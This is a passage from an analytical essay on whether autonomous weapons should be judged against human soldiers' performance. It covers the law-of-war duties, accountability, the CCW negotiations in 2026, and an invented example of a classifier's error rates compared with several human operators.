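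Some of the machine's supposed advantages also depend on which people it replaces. A Reaper crew in the United States can wait for a better view without risking their lives, just as a machine can. Trabucco and Heller add that a machine will not mistake a vehicle for a military one because it expects to find the enemy. But a classifier can be similarly biased if its training images showed mostly military vehicles or if its threshold for labeling a vehicle military is low. Their example of good machine recognition is a security scanner that identifies weapons with nearly 95% accuracy as people walk through a doorway, a much easier task than judging a distant figure in a field.

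Heller goes further in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* and predicts that it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers ever will. Human weakness makes a standard based on human performance easier to meet, but evidence of that weakness cannot show that a machine will meet it.

### Duties that a score does not cover

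The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Deciding whether to attack therefore involves more than identifying a target (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Attackers must meet all three duties even if an automated system performs better than a soldier would.

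The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit. A weapon could fail this test and still make fewer errors on average than soldiers. Suppose soldiers misidentify 4% of civilian vehicles everywhere, while a machine misidentifies 1% in nine districts and 20% in a tenth. If the districts have equal traffic, the machine's average error rate is 2.9%, lower than the soldiers', but in the tenth district it is five times as likely as they are to misidentify a civilian vehicle. A commander who does not know which district that is cannot anticipate the effects of an attack there.

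The errors could also fall mainly on one group of people. Before the treaty conference of November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organizations listed algorithmic bias among the dangers of these weapons.

Trabucco and Heller's partial answer is to let a weapon attack only categories of target that are unquestionably lawful. The ICRC similarly wants to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. Trabucco and Heller believe their limit would practically guarantee compliance with the duty of distinction. The ICRC claims only that the risk would be much lower, which is more plausible, because software restricted to attacking tanks can still misclassify a tractor as one.

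The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people, while Trabucco and Heller want to test whether such weapons could outperform soldiers.

Even perfect recognition would leave some legal questions open. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use. A classifier that labels it "bus" is right both times, but the bus is a lawful target only while the military is using it. Correct labels also do not settle proportionality. If a tank stands beside a crowded clinic, someone still has to weigh the military value of destroying the tank against the likely harm to the patients.

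Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that they examine only distinction, and that machines lag furthest behind people in judgment. But they argue that soldiers may not be good at such judgments either, and that some of these judgments are simpler than critics think. For example, to respect a surrender, a machine mainly has to recognize a white flag or raised hands. This is a fair answer for surrender, but the law also protects wounded soldiers who can no longer fight, including unconscious soldiers who can't give any signal.

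The law does compare methods of attack in one respect, because attackers must take all feasible precautions to minimize harm to civilians when choosing their weapons and methods. Trabucco and Heller conclude that a state with autonomous weapons that comply with the law better than its soldiers do would have a legal duty to use them. That follows if both options are otherwise lawful. A weapon that cannot meet the other legal duties remains unlawful even if the available soldiers would do worse, since the commander can also hold fire.

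### Responsibility for the decision and its mistakes

Another objection would apply even if the machine were highly accurate. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it.

Heller replies that an autonomous weapon follows targeting rules that people gave it, so whoever chose the rules has decided to kill. He thinks critics greatly overstate the gaps in accountability. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, expects militaries to assign responsibility for these weapons as they already do when ships run aground. She points out that Navy F/A-18 pilots must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer is more reliable, though they are still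 responsible for the aircraft.

The comparison with a catapult launch is limited because the Navy finds out within seconds whether the computer flew correctly, but after a strike it may never learn who was in the truck. Heller's reply also works better for intended attacks than for mistakes. A commander can choose the rule "attack tanks", but the training images largely determine what the software classifies as a tank, so if it attacks a tractor by mistake, nobody chose that target.

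The same is true when a soldier makes an honest mistake, so the objection is weak as a general contrast between people and machines. It is stronger when the commander could not have foreseen the machine's mistakes, which again raises the ICRC's concern about predictability.

Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, held that a machine should not decide to use force because it cannot do justice to the gravity of doing so, "even if it may be more accurate than humans". His objection contradicts Trabucco and Heller's claim that the ethical case for a ban necessarily assumes that machines will never outperform soldiers. Their better reply is that banning the more accurate weapon would mean accepting more deaths so that people do the killing. Target tests cannot resolve whether accepting those deaths is ever justified, because the disagreement is moral.

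### What official texts require

The 2023 version of the US directive on autonomy in weapons calls for human judgment but does not require weapons to outperform human operators. It does require realistic testing, training, and controls that operators can readily understand. Training may reduce automation bias, and testing could reveal how often a weapon misidentifies civilian vehicles, but the directive does not require the military to give operators the same test.

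International talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument on these weapons. The group's chair summarized the elements at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said they define the weapons, affirm existing law, call for control and human judgment, and cover risk reduction and responsibility. He did not mention a human performance standard.

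An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), is more detailed but also contains no human benchmark. Under it, states should test the weapons, including in realistic simulations, and take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". These are recommendations rather than duties because the draft uses "should". In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked for changes to the wording because it wants a binding text.

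Late in the talks, the draft still contained provisions on automation bias, which a delegation praised, according to a United Nations transcript. The wording kept changing, and after the agreement Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The December draft is therefore an unreliable guide to the exact terms states accepted.

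States also disagree about how much the elements bind them. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that they create no new obligations and that their references to control and human judgment set no new legal standards. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that these weapons could significantly reduce harm. Russia offered no error rates to support this relative-performance argument.

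Requiring human judgment is different from requiring a weapon to match human performance. A weapon might classify targets better than every soldier in a test and still fail the first requirement because nobody can control its effects. A weapon under close control might also classify targets worse than an average soldier.

The group's definition affects which systems any future rule would cover. The chair explained that a system still counts as autonomous if people give it a category of targets and it decides which objects to attack. He distinguished such a category from a specific group that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. On this reading, the Swedish drone that ranked vehicles and chose one would probably be covered, while a Ukrainian drone that follows the vehicle its pilot selected probably would not.

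The CCW's review conference in November 2026 set none of these standards. It gave states two years to develop an instrument and left open whether the instrument will be binding, A News reported. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". States could use the two years to add a duty to test operators and weapons under the same conditions.

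Other proposals regulate the human role directly. ARI, a US advocacy group, wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defense and waivers for commanders. Five seconds would prevent the fastest rubber-stamping but would not ensure a real check. The West Point cadets had seven or ten seconds just to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. ARI also proposes making developers document a system's training data and known failures before they win a contract, which would be more useful for comparing people and machines.

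### Which soldier sets the standard

"At least as well as a soldier" is incomplete until someone chooses the soldier. In this invented example, a classifier and three human comparators search the district where 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military:

| | Military vehicles found | Civilian vehicles reported as military | Does the classifier do at least as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 16 of 20 | 29 of 980 | |
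| Average operator | 16 of 20 | 49 of 980 | Yes |
| Best trained crew | 18 of 20 | 10 of 980 | No |
| Tired operator on a poor link | 12 of 20 | 78 of 980 | Yes |

With the same performance, the classifier passes against two of the comparators and fails against the third. A worse classifier that found 14 military vehicles and wrongly reported 60 civilian ones would pass only against the tired operator.

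A human performance standard could be based on the average operator, the best crew, or a tired operator, and there is a case for each. The average operator represents ordinary practice, while the best crew shows what the military can achieve with effort. The tired operator may be the person who would actually make the decision. Long watches and poor video can both lower accuracy, and a whole-system comparison would include those conditions.

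A legal standard based on a tired operator's performance would let a military get a mediocre weapon approved by overworking its crews or refusing to pay for a better communications link. The duty to take feasible precautions suggests a stricter standard, which would compare the weapon with the best arrangement the attacker could reasonably have provided. If a rested crew could take over in an hour and the attack could wait, the fairer comparison is with that crew. If the communications link is certain to fail and the target is an incoming missile, even a tired operator may not be a real alternative.

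Meeting the human standard would still not make every attack lawful. In the example, 29 of the 45 vehicles the classifier reports are civilian. It performs better than the average operator, but a commander who knew those figures could not responsibly attack every vehicle it reported.
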